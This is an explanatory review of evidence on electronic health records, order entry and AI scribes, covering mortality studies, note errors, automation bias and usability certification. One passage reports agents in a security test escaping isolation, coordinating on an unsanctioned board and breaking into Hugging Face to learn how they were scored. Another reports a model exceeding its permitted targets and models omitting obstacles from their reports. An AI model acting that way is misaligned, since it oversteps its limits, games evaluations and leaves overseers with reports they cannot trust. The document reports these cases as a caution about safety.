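Stanford's children's hospital later reported that its mortality fell by 20% in the 18 months after it introduced CPOE in 2007, about two fewer deaths per 1,000 discharges (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality*, 2010). Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, stressed that this was a correlation. The hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing, created rapid response teams and started a training program for new nurses. Discounting the Pittsburgh deaths because other things changed would mean discounting the Stanford improvement for the same reason.

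The hospitals in Pittsburgh and Seattle used the same product but prepared for it differently. It is reasonable to guess that the preparation helped, but the comparison falls short of a natural experiment because the two hospitals differ in many other ways and mortality at a single hospital varies considerably anyway.

### Comparisons across many hospitals

The best summary of the evidence on drug injuries is *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014), which pooled studies comparing computerized provider order entry (CPOE) with paper orders. In six studies, preventable drug injuries were 0.47 times as common with CPOE as with paper (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). In 16 studies, medication errors fell by a similar proportion. These are net effects, since the CPOE figures include injuries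 from new, software-related errors. The review excluded studies that relied only on staff reporting incidents, which catches between 0.2% and 6% of medication events.

The main weakness is that 13 of the 16 studies only compared a hospital before and after adopting CPOE, so the estimated effect includes anything else that improved in the meantime. Hospitals with the most errors at the start improved the most, which could mean that CPOE helped or that an unusually bad period ended. Nuckols and colleagues excluded children, so their result doesn't contradict the one from Pittsburgh. They also tried not to count drugs given at the wrong time as errors, and delay is one of the suspected causes in Pittsburgh. "About half" is still the best available estimate for adults, though the true figure could be quite different.

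Deaths are harder to study because most are unrelated to the record. Bogale, Derseh and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, reviewed 54 studies. According to their table, 23 found significantly lower mortality with electronic records, 29 found no significant difference and 2 found higher mortality. (The figures in their abstract add up to 20, 32 and 2.) The two unfavorable studies are Han's and a randomized trial of an alert for acute kidney injury. That trial's main outcome combined death with worsening kidney injury and dialysis, so it did little to test whether adopting an EHR increases mortality.

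If electronic records made no difference, chance would produce one or two significant results in each direction among 54 studies. The two unfavorable results are therefore about what chance would produce, but the 23 favorable ones are far more. Bias could account for some of the favorable results, since before-and-after comparisons were common here as well. Bogale and colleagues pooled 42 of the studies and estimated the odds of death with electronic records at 0.94 times the odds without them, with an interval of 0.89 to 0.99. If 10% of patients would otherwise die, about 9.5% would die with electronic records, a small benefit that might be zero.

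These averages could hide a dangerous period just after a hospital switches to a new EHR. Barnett, Mehrotra and Jena (2016) looked for one in a study for the BMJ. They compared Medicare patients in the 90 days before and after 17 hospitals moved all inpatient care to a new EHR on a single day in 2011 or 2012, using patients at 399 other hospitals in the same regions as a control. The switch did not appear to affect outcomes, although Barnett told MedCity News, "We thought that we would see a dramatic spike" (*Study: Single-day EHR rollout doesn't appear to affect outcomes*, 2016).

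The 30-day death rate rose from 6.74% to 7.15%, and safety events rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per 1,000 admissions, but neither change was statistically significant. No outcome changed significantly relative to the control hospitals.

This rules out anything like the doubling in Pittsburgh as the normal result of a fast switch, at least for older patients, but a smaller rise remains possible. By a rough calculation, the raw change in mortality is consistent with a true effect anywhere from about zero to 0.8 percentage points. If the new systems had caused the observed rise of 0.41 points, it would amount to about 108 extra deaths among the 26,453 admissions after the switch.

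Results also varied widely among the 17 hospitals, but they varied just as much among hospitals that had not installed a new EHR. Barnett and colleagues concluded that studying an EHR at any single hospital is "problematic", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study: New EHR Go-Lives Don't Impede Patient Care*. That concern applies equally to the unfavorable results from Pittsburgh and the favorable results from Stanford.

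Some evidence links changing EHRs to short-lived medication safety problems. At one academic health system, reports of pediatric medication safety problems rose fivefold after a change of EHR and returned to normal after three months, according to *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*. Some of that rise may have occurred because staff were watching the new system more closely.

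### Mortality as systems matured

Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, asked whether the effect changes with time. They followed 3,249 hospitals from 2008 to 2013 and counted how many basic EHR functions each one had, rather than just recording whether it had an EHR. They measured deaths within 30 days among patients aged 65 or over with one of 15 common conditions.

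They found three associations:

- Each function that a hospital already had in 2008 went with mortality 0.11 percentage points higher.
- For each of those functions, mortality then fell by 0.09 points a year.
- Each function that a hospital added after 2008 went with a fall of 0.21 points a year.

The average hospital started with 5.7 functions (Meszaros, 2018, *Despite initial challenges, EHRs are being associated with reduced hospital mortality rates*). At 0.11 points per function, its mortality was 0.63 points higher than it would have been with none, on an average of 13.46 deaths per 100 admissions. Mortality then fell by 0.09 points per function each year, or 0.51 points in total, which offset the initial increase after about 15 months. The average hospital also added 0.6 functions a year, worth a further fall of 0.13 points.

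The study does not show that a new EHR raises mortality for 15 months and lowers it afterwards. The 0.11 points come from comparing different hospitals in 2008, and nobody observed mortality rising when a hospital installed software. Hospitals that had bought more software by then may have had sicker patients in ways the statistical adjustment missed. The 15 months also start in 2008, when some of the functions may have been in use for years, so they do not measure how long a new system takes to benefit patients.

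The falling mortality has other possible explanations too. A hospital that starts with unusually high mortality will tend to move back towards the average whatever it does. A hospital that is adding software may also be improving in other ways. UCSF's *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018) reports a suggestion by Lin and colleagues that an EHR project at a small hospital could prompt wider efforts to improve quality. The gains were mostly at small and nonteaching hospitals. At large and teaching hospitals, adopters did not do significantly better than nonadopters.

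The estimates are also suspiciously large. Together they imply a fall of about 0.64 points a year, which over five years would prevent nearly a quarter of all deaths. The pooled estimate from Bogale and colleagues is closer to 6%. It would be surprising if software alone made such a big difference.

A more direct comparison found much less evidence of harm. In *Electronic Health Records and Quality of Care*, Yanamadala, Morrison and colleagues (2016) studied hospitals in six states that had no EHR in 2008, comparing those that had adopted one by 2011 with those that had not. They found no consistent effect on deaths, readmissions or complications. Medical patients at hospitals with a full EHR had 41% fewer complications than those at nonadopting hospitals. Surgical patients at hospitals with a partial EHR had twice the risk of death, although the paper's text describes this as a reduction.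 The study made many comparisons and included few nonadopters, so neither result deserves much weight alone.

### Did subsidized speed harm patients?

A common criticism of the HITECH Act is that it pushed hospitals into using EHRs too fast and that patients suffered for it. For this to be right, four things have to be true:

1. The payments led hospitals to adopt EHRs sooner than they otherwise would have.
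2. Hospitals in a hurry chose worse systems or installed them less carefully.
3. Those choices caused extra harm.
4. The extra harm was greater than the harm from using paper for longer.

Adler-Milstein and Jha found that the payments sped up adoption. It is less clear whether haste led to worse choices. The payment schedule gave hospitals a reason to hurry, but none of these studies measured how long subsidized hospitals spent on preparation and testing.

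*The Impact of Meaningful Use and Electronic Health Records* (Trout, Chen and colleagues, 2022) offers weak evidence on patient safety from 349 hospitals in 2013. Compared with hospitals that had a partial EHR or none, those with a full EHR that had not attested to Meaningful Use did better on three of eight safety indicators, and those that had attested did better on two. Neither group differed from the comparison group on the overall safety score. The comparison group had only 32 hospitals, and some of the reported reductions exceed 100%, which is impossible for a rate.

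The evidence from Pittsburgh makes it plausible that careless installation can cause harm, and the errors in Philadelphia show some of the ways. But critics tend to confuse how soon a hospital commits to an EHR with how quickly it switches over once it is ready. A hospital can prepare for two years and switch in a day. Judy Faulkner, the founder of Epic, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *'Rip the Band-Aid off'* that slow installations create "too many interim workloads that keep changing". She has a product to sell, but Barnett's results are at least consistent with her view.

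The comparison with paper is the hardest part for critics to answer. If CPOE cuts preventable drug injuries from 100 a year to 47 at the hospital using paper, as Nuckols and colleagues estimate, each year of delay leads to 53 injuries that CPOE would have prevented. A rushed installation would leave patients worse off only if it caused more than 53 extra injuries for each year of delay it avoided. That could happen at a hospital that handled the installation very badly, but it seems unlikely for the country as a whole. Fewer extra deaths would be enough to outweigh the lives saved, because the estimated effect of EHRs on deaths is small.

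The dates are a further problem:

| Evidence | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koppel and colleagues | 2002–2004 | 22 risks of medication error |
| Han and colleagues | published 2005 | Higher mortality |
| Lin and colleagues, existing functions | 2008 | Higher mortality |
| Lin and colleagues, added functions | 2008–2013 | Lower mortality |
| Yanamadala and colleagues | 2008–2011 | No consistent effect |
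| Barnett and colleagues | 2011–2012 | No significant change |

The most worrying findings come from hospitals that bought their systems without HITECH subsidies, which began only in 2011. HITECH also did not pay for the later, troubled rollout at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Functions that hospitals added as the subsidies took effect were associated with lower mortality.

The subsidy may still have caused harm. Hospitals that adopted records before 2009 may have been the most eager and best prepared, in which case a program that brought in the rest could have done more harm than the early studies suggest. Products may also have improved since then, which would have reduced the harm. On present evidence, the claim that rapid, subsidized adoption harmed patients overall is unproven and probably wrong. It is quite likely that deadlines left some hospitals too little time to prepare and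 that some patients were harmed as a result, but nobody has measured this.

### How to isolate the effect of speed

The cleanest test would have been an experiment in which Congress offered every hospital the same total payment but set deadlines by lot. Researchers could then have compared hospitals with early and late deadlines. That experiment is no longer possible, but the program did produce some variation that researchers can use.

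Researchers could compare deaths and injuries at hospitals that were eligible for the payments with those at hospitals that were not, as Adler-Milstein and Jha did for adoption. But patients at the ineligible hospitals face different risks, since many are psychiatric or rehabilitation patients. The payment formula might allow a better comparison, because two hospitals with the same number of discharges could stand to gain quite different sums, depending on Medicare's share of their inpatient days. If rushed adoption harmed patients, the hospitals with more money at stake should have spent less time preparing and then had worse patient outcomes, after adjusting for their older patients.

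Freedman, Lin and Prince used records from 2003 to 2010 to compare patients at the same hospitals before and after adoption. They checked that safety had not already been changing before the software arrived, and that adoption had no apparent effect on problems it shouldn't affect, such as surgical accidents. CPOE reduced complications after surgery by 11% among patients with few other illnesses, with most of the reduction coming a year or more after adoption. It had no significant effect on more complicated cases. McCullough, Parente and Town (2013), however, found that health IT reduced deaths only among the most complex patients. A study of installation speed would be more convincing if it used similar methods, and it would need to look at these groups separately, since a hurried installation could harm only one of them.

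Such a study would also need about 255,000 admissions in each group of a simple comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality from 7.0% to 7.2%. That is roughly ten times as many as Barnett and colleagues had at their 17 hospitals. Medicare's records could supply that many, but it would be harder to find a reliable account of when each hospital signed its contract, how much testing and training it did, and on what day it switched on the system.

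## How language models fail at work, compared with health records

Research on language models at work has found many kinds of error but offers little evidence on how many patients those errors harm. Early research on order entry had the same gap. Most studies of language models examine drafts before a clinician has corrected them, so the error rates they report are probably higher than the rates in signed records.

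### Errors in ambient scribes' notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at UC Davis Health in California in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found that 18% of these drafts left out something they would have included, and 11.5% contained a hallucination, a statement the model had made up. They also found that 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong dose or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If those drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 contained an error that serious. The physicians were volunteers judging notes of their own visits, usually a few hours later, so they may have missed some errors.

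In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial AI scribes the same 142 consultations, none involving a real patient. AI models searched the 565 notes for errors, and a panel of AI models then discarded any finding it could reasonably dispute. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes. The scribes had no patient record to consult, which in a real clinic might have supplied the patient's name and the date. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes contained an error.

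The 31.3% figure depends heavily on how strict the panel was. When Fox and colleagues relaxed the instructions for a sample of notes, the share of suspected errors that the reviewing model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two clinicians upheld nearly all the confirmed errors they checked, but they also accepted as errors all 13 rejected ones mixed in with them. Either the panel was too strict or clinicians tend to agree with whatever a checker shows them. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often scribes make errors, and the audit is more useful for identifying the kinds of error they make.

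The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario (2026) reviewed the tests the province used to approve 20 scribes. Each vendor submitted notes on two simulated visits. In at least one test, 12 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine made up content, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health. These figures count products, so they do not show what share of notes had errors. The products may have improved since. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) dates the tests to 2024 or earlier, while the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank, says the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025.

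Human notes have errors too. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports a study in which 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of the same five visits. Thirty raters, who did not know who had written each note, scored the human notes higher for every visit. At the widest gap, the human notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3, according to HealthDay (2026), but two of the five differences were not statistically significant, according to a report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026). The clinicians also weren't writing under the pressures of a real clinic. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's own comparison, which found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and in 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits. On those figures, switching to the scribe raises the rate by 11 percentage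 points, much less than the 31% alone suggests.

### Scattered information and incomplete summaries

At the Philadelphia hospital that Koppel and colleagues studied, a doctor might have to open 20 screens to see all of one patient's drugs. A language model can improve on this by putting the same information in one paragraph, but it can also leave out a drug. An incomplete summary can look complete, while a doctor who had opened only some of the 20 screens knew there were more to open.

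Information can be lost when software selects documents for the prompt, and again when the model selects facts from them. The Brussels assistant reads only recent documents from outside providers, because Griot and colleagues assumed that discharge letters would contain all the history a clinician needs. If only an older letter mentioned a bad reaction to an anesthetic, the model would not receive that information.

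In one of Fox's consultations, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note recorded the advice that followed but not the diagnosis. All omissions of this type came from one product, with both note templates the team tried, so its vendor may be able to fix the problem by changing the format. But *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025) found omissions of some kind in the output of all six scribes it compared, even though it rated all their notes good or excellent.

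Agents have a similar problem on long tasks. When a session grows too long for the model to handle, the software replaces earlier work with a summary. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can lose details, such as why an attempted fix failed, and has given its newer coding agent a way to keep separate notes.

### Ignored warnings and unread drafts

An EHR can show a doctor a warning about a dangerous order, but the warning is useless if she dismisses it unread. Similarly, a draft written by a language model is safe only if the person who signs it reads it properly.

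Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own judgment. People affected by it act on wrong outputs and overlook problems that the system failed to flag. AHRQ compares clinicians who use AI with pilots in the 1970s and 1980s, whose job became supervising autopilots. Those pilots at first missed warnings, trusted the automation too much and lost manual skills. The aviation industry reduced these problems through research, redesign and training.

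Doctors tend to stop reading warnings in health records because most are irrelevant. Most drafts from a language model are fine, so doctors stop reading them closely. As the model becomes more accurate, they have less reason to look for the errors that remain.

Biro and colleagues tested this by asking 20 primary care physicians to edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to fix the errors adequately. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The study was small, and physicians may take more care when a real patient will read the reply.

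Editing data from real clinics are harder to interpret. At UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 14.9% of drafts unedited. The physicians who assessed drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them, so many of the unedited drafts may have needed no changes, though careless review could also explain some. The variation between physicians is more worrying. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another, which is hard to explain by differences in the drafts alone.

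Clinicians also reject many drafts. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 professionals at a New York health system used 19.4% of the drafted replies. In a Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (2025), clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies, but most of those replies kept no more than a tenth of its text. One draft advised a patient who had had norovirus to wait three weeks before sending in a stool sample. The clinician, who had seen which test the sample was for, told the patient to wait four weeks.

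### Copied notes and invented text

Clinicians who use EHRs often save time by copying an earlier note forward or by using a template that fills in standard findings. Both can put something untrue in the record. A template might describe a normal lung exam when nobody listened to the patient's lungs.

Two of Fox's three scribes made much the same error without a template, writing physical examinations into notes of telephone consultations. In one consultation, the clinician said that she would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the note described an examination of the rash. This probably happened because a language model writes what usually comes next in this kind of document, and a note about a rash usually includes an examination.

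Other invented details were more dangerous. When one patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, the note listed an aspirin allergy. The patient had chest pain, so the false allergy could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed a paracetamol dose of one tablet at a time, when the clinician had said up to two.

Models can also add true information that is not in the source. In *What's Going On With Me* (2025), GPT-4, an older model, rewrote discharge letters for patients. About 24% of the 860 sentences contained medical information not in the original letters. Only 31 sentences (3.6%) were medically incorrect, so most of the additions were presumably harmless or helpful, but a patient could not tell which sentences came from the hospital.

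Copied text is easier to detect than invented text because software can compare two notes and highlight the passages they share. To find invented text, someone has to compare the note with a recording of the visit, if the clinic has kept one. Copying can also spread invented text. Once a clinician signs a note with an invented aspirin allergy, colleagues may copy it into later notes, and an AI assistant that reads past notes may repeat it in its next summary.

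### Changes that nobody announces

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier gentamicin example changes its code for the creatinine test. The EHR no longer recognizes the result, so it stops warning the doctor about poor kidney function. An unsafe order then looks the same to the doctor as a safe one.

Vendors can change a language model just as quietly, by replacing it on their own servers. Fox and colleagues audited three products and got no version number from any of them. They collected some of their notes in June 2026 and most of the rest in August, and could not tell which version had written which note.

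An update can improve a model overall and still make it worse at something a deployer relies on. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that both models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most alignment tests. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If a hospital agent with this fault couldn't open another clinic's records, it might return a medication list that looks complete but isn't. Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions, so the risk depends partly on how a deployer sets up the model.

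Deployers' own changes also affect results, and can improve them. At the New York health system, refining the prompt raised the use of drafted replies from 12% to 20%. Changing the model can alter the output even when the prompt stays the same. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (2026), different models wrote noticeably different notes from the same instructions.

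Changing an EHR setting usually affects one rule or screen, and someone can look up its old value. A new model may behave differently on any task, and no list of settings shows which tasks are affected.

### False statements that read well

EHRs can display false information but rarely generate it. Language models write false statements in the same confident prose as true ones, so readers can't spot errors by looking for awkward writing.

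Some errors are still easy to spot. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), Dutch cardiologists describe a scribe that turned pantoprazole, a stomach drug, into the Dutch for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart drug, into "patient reports no fun". Clinicians are unlikely to act on either. But one of Fox's scribes replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. This kind of error is much more dangerous because it looks like an ordinary prescription.

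Lawyers have had the same problem. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The names and citations were plausible, and when one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, he got a reply that it was. The judge penalized the lawyers partly because they stood by the decisions after others had questioned them. Anyone could have found the error by looking up the cases in a legal database. A clinician checking a note often has no comparable source, because she may have only her memory of the conversation to check it against.

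### Different answers to the same input

An EHR should show the same warning each time it receives the same order with the same patient data and settings. A language model usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so it can produce two different notes from the same recording.

An AI scribe can write different notes from the same recording, which makes tests less informative. Ontario's scribe vendors generated their test notes offline, and the auditors pointed out that a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result, though they did not report that any vendor had done so. Even without such selection, repeated tests can miss errors. If a scribe makes a certain error in 5% of attempts, a hospital that runs the same recording ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing it. Incidents are also harder to investigate, because the note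 may come out right when someone repeats the steps.

### Agents that act

Machines acted on electronic orders long before language models existed. A pharmacy robot helped deliver the 39 antibiotic pills to the 16-year-old patient, but it followed a fixed procedure. A language model agent chooses its own steps, so it can handle tasks that nobody has fully specified, but it may also do something nobody anticipated.

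Even a simple automatic action can cause trouble. The Ontario auditors reported that in September 2024, a former staff member's AI transcription tool recorded a hospital meeting where staff discussed patients, then sent notes to current and former staff. The tool may have worked as its vendor intended, but the hospital had never approved it.

The best-known failure of more capable agents happened outside health care. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how OpenAI was scoring the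 test.

These agents were working on hacking tasks, so the incident is poor evidence of how often an agent in an office would do anything similar, but it shows that agents can get past barriers their deployers rely on. Newer models may be less prone to this. OpenAI later built a test, modeled on the incident, in which models face difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A model can do well on this test and still fail in other ways.

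### What users gain

The evidence on scribes' benefits is better than the evidence on their harms because it includes randomized trials. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or a control group. Over two months, physicians assigned Nabla reduced their time writing notes by 9.5% relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). The reduction with DAX was 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits, so the saving per visit with a scribe was probably larger.

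Burnout and workload scores also improved for both groups, although the physicians knew they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers. On average, they reported "occasional" inaccuracies that mattered clinically. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. There was one mild adverse event.

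Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* summarizes a second randomized trial, which found a larger benefit. Clinicians spent about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) less on documentation each day and felt less exhausted. The quality of their notes did not fall, and their diagnostic billing codes became more accurate.

Studies without randomization also tend to find modest savings. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* describes a study of 3,442 physicians whose time on notes fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes per visit. It also fell among physicians without a scribe, from 5.0 to 4.7 minutes, so the scribe may have saved only about 12 seconds per visit. Users often believe they save far more. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (2026), software logs showed a saving of 13.6 minutes a day, or just over an hour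 in a five-day week, while most physicians reported saving hours a week outside clinic time.

Scribes may have benefits besides saving time. Mass General Brigham reports a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, in which the researchers thought the time saved was too small to fully explain changes in burnout. The Dutch cardiologists gave another plausible reason, which is that they could look at the patient instead of the keyboard.

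The case for drafted replies is weaker. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) includes 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. Raters often judged the drafts to be as good as clinicians' own or better, but in clinics, adoption was low, nearly all drafts needed edits, and time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study that analyzed 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors and tested drafts from six models. The drafts often missed clinical context and could add to clinicians' editing, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

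### Does human review solve the problem?

Vendors and hospitals often say that errors in drafts are acceptable because a clinician reviews every draft before it takes effect. Review can work. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in health care, cites a study of notes dictated with speech recognition in which human review cut the share with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. But checking a language model's draft may be harder, because the author of a dictated note has just spoken the words and can see when the text differs.

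| Error | What the reviewer would have to do |
|---|---|
| A drug name that makes no sense | Read the sentence |
| A plausible but wrong dose | Remember the dose or look it up |
| An examination that never happened | Read a normal-looking passage and recall that it is false |
| A diagnosis missing from a note | Notice that something is absent |
| A drug missing from a record summary | Read the record |
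| An obstacle that an agent did not mention | Repeat or inspect the agent's work |

The last three failures are the hardest to catch because nothing in the text is wrong. To catch an omission from a record summary, the reviewer has to read the record itself, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

The error rate of drafts is a poor guide to the safety of signed notes, because much depends on how well clinicians review them. If 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as at UC Davis, a clinic that produces 1,000 notes a week starts with 53 flawed drafts. If its clinicians review as effectively as those in the speech recognition study, about 7 would remain uncorrected. If they correct only 30% of errors, roughly what the physicians in Biro's study managed with drafted replies, 37 would remain. These rates come from different tasks, so the results are an illustration,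 not a forecast.

Careful checking also takes up the time that the tool saves. The physicians who saved 13.6 minutes a day had already done whatever checking they thought necessary. If they saw 15 patients a day, they saved about 54 seconds per patient, so one more minute of checking per note would have eliminated the saving. *For the record* cites a simulation in which editing a draft took 4.5 minutes on average. Reviewers of drafted replies have extra work because the New York system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply. A scribe that saves no time may still be worth having if it makes visits better or clinicians less exhausted, but an employer that uses the expected saving to schedule more patients leaves less time for review.

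The Ontario auditors recommend that AI scribes require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed each note. This would make responsibility clearer and might prompt some doctors to read more carefully. But a doctor can confirm without reading the note, so counting confirmations would have the same weakness as Meaningful Use.

Some errors do get past reviewers. ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit, surveyed 124 people in 2026, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The 9% is not an error rate, because each respondent may have been answering for thousands of outputs or for very few, and ECRI did not measure how many patients were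 harmed. The most worrying figure may be the 35% who were unsure, because tracking such errors is close to the core of their jobs. ECRI has since opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors, but voluntary reports may decline as a tool becomes familiar, as user feedback did in Brussels once the assistant was in routine use.

Reviewers with little time can at least start with the most dangerous errors. In Fox's audit, the largest group of these involved allergies and medications. A clinician with one minute should check those first, then check that the note contains the diagnosis and that any examination it describes took place. For a summary of a long record, the software could link each statement to its source. This would make false statements quicker to find, but it would not reveal omissions.

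## Usability standards and product certification

The way a screen presents a draft affects how many errors a clinician catches in a minute of review. This is part of usability, which is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily specified users can do specified tasks with a system. ONC has required vendors to test the usability of certified EHRs for more than a decade, so there is a record of what such a requirement can achieve and where it falls short.

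### Usability, satisfaction and features

A system that users like is not necessarily usable. If the hospital in the gentamicin example turned off its kidney warnings, fewer messages would interrupt doctors, and they would finish their orders faster. Efficiency would improve, and satisfaction probably would too, but effectiveness would get worse because more patients with failing kidneys would get the usual dose. Users can also misjudge effectiveness, as the physicians in Biro's study did with AI-drafted replies.

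A system can have the right features and still be hard to use. The order entry system in Philadelphia spread a patient's drugs over up to 20 screens, which a buyer comparing lists of features would not have noticed.

Usability also depends on the user and the task. A pharmacist who checks doses all day may easily use a screen that confuses a new doctor on a night shift. A usability test result therefore means little without a description of the participants and the tasks they performed.

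### Does poor usability harm patients?

Much of the evidence comes from overlapping teams at MedStar Health, a hospital system in the Washington area. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Usability and Safety Challenges in Pediatric Settings* (2018), Ratwani, Savage and colleagues analyzed 9,000 reports of pediatric medication events that staff at three institutions filed between 2012 and 2017. They judged that a usability problem contributed to 3,243 of the events (36%), and that 609 of those might have harmed the child. The most common problems were confusing displays and poor feedback from the system, and the most common error was a wrong dose.

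Ratwani and colleagues selected reports that probably involved the EHR, so their finding doesn't mean that bad design causes a third of medication errors in children.

In *Electronic Health Record Usability Issues and Potential Contribution to Patient Harm*, Howe, Adams and colleagues (2018) searched 1.735 million safety reports from Pennsylvania and a large health system nearby and found only 557 (0.03%) that described possible harm and explicitly pointed to EHR usability. Most of the patients in these reports needed only monitoring. Seven may have suffered permanent harm, and two may have died or needed life-saving treatment.

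The two percentages differ more than a thousandfold mainly because the researchers chose reports differently. Howe and colleagues counted a report only if it named an EHR vendor or product, which a nurse describing a wrong dose has little reason to do. The 557 reports are therefore best read as a minimum. Among the 1,956 reports that named a vendor or product and described possible harm, 28% pointed to usability, not far from the pediatric figure. Neither study can give a rate of harm, since staff report only a small share of events and a short report may not reveal the cause.

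*Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (Classen, Longhurst and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' ratings of their EHR at 112 hospitals with each hospital's score on a medication safety test. In the test, staff enter dangerous orders for imaginary patients and see which ones trigger a warning. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale was associated with a safety score 1.1 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 1.6).

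The relationship between the ratings and hospitals' safety scores is very weak. Going from the worst possible rating to the best would correspond to an increase of only 4.4 points. By comparison, the scores ranged from 29.7% to 97.3%, and hospitals in the Northeast scored 14.5 points higher than comparable ones in the Midwest. For warnings that depend on laboratory results, such as the one for gentamicin, higher ratings went with slightly lower scores.

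The finding also warrants caution because, on average, only 18% of the clinicians invited at each organization answered the survey. The confidence interval looks too narrow for a study with 5,689 doctors but only 112 safety scores, although Classen and colleagues report getting the same result when they counted each health system once. The paper describes 1 as the best rating, which would reverse the finding, but this is probably an error. Doctors gave reliability the highest average number (4.0) and efficiency the lowest (2.8), which is much more plausible if 5 is best.

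Classen and colleagues suspect that hospitals that put more work into their EHR end up with both happier doctors and better warnings, and they do not claim that better usability caused the higher scores. The incident reports are stronger evidence that poor usability contributes to some harm. The survey mostly suggests that doctors' opinions of a system are a poor measure of its safety.

### What vendors had to test

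ONC's usability requirement is a certification criterion called safety-enhanced design. The first version covered eight capabilities, most involving drugs, such as CPOE, interaction warnings and electronic prescribing. For each one, the vendor had to follow a user-centered design process, in which designers study how people work and try out designs with them. The vendor then ran a summative test, in which representative users carried out set tasks with the finished design.

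The vendor reported who the test users were, what they had to do, how many succeeded, how long they took, what errors they made and how satisfied they were. ONC published these reports with its list of certified products.

The criterion had no pass mark, so a vendor could have reported that half the users ordered the wrong dose and still received its certificate. The approach relied on hospitals reading the reports and buying better products, or on vendors fixing problems to avoid embarrassment.

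Ratwani, Benda and colleagues checked the reports in *Electronic Health Record Vendor Adherence to Usability Certification Requirements and Testing Standards* (2015). They looked for reports from the 50 vendors whose products the most clinicians had used to attest to Meaningful Use, and could review 41:

| What the report showed | Vendors (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Did not state a user-centered design process | 14 (34%) |
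| Tested fewer than 15 people | 26 (63%) |
| Tested at least 15 people with clinical backgrounds | 9 (22%) |
| Tested no physicians | 7 (17%) |
| Used the vendor's own employees | 2 (5%) |

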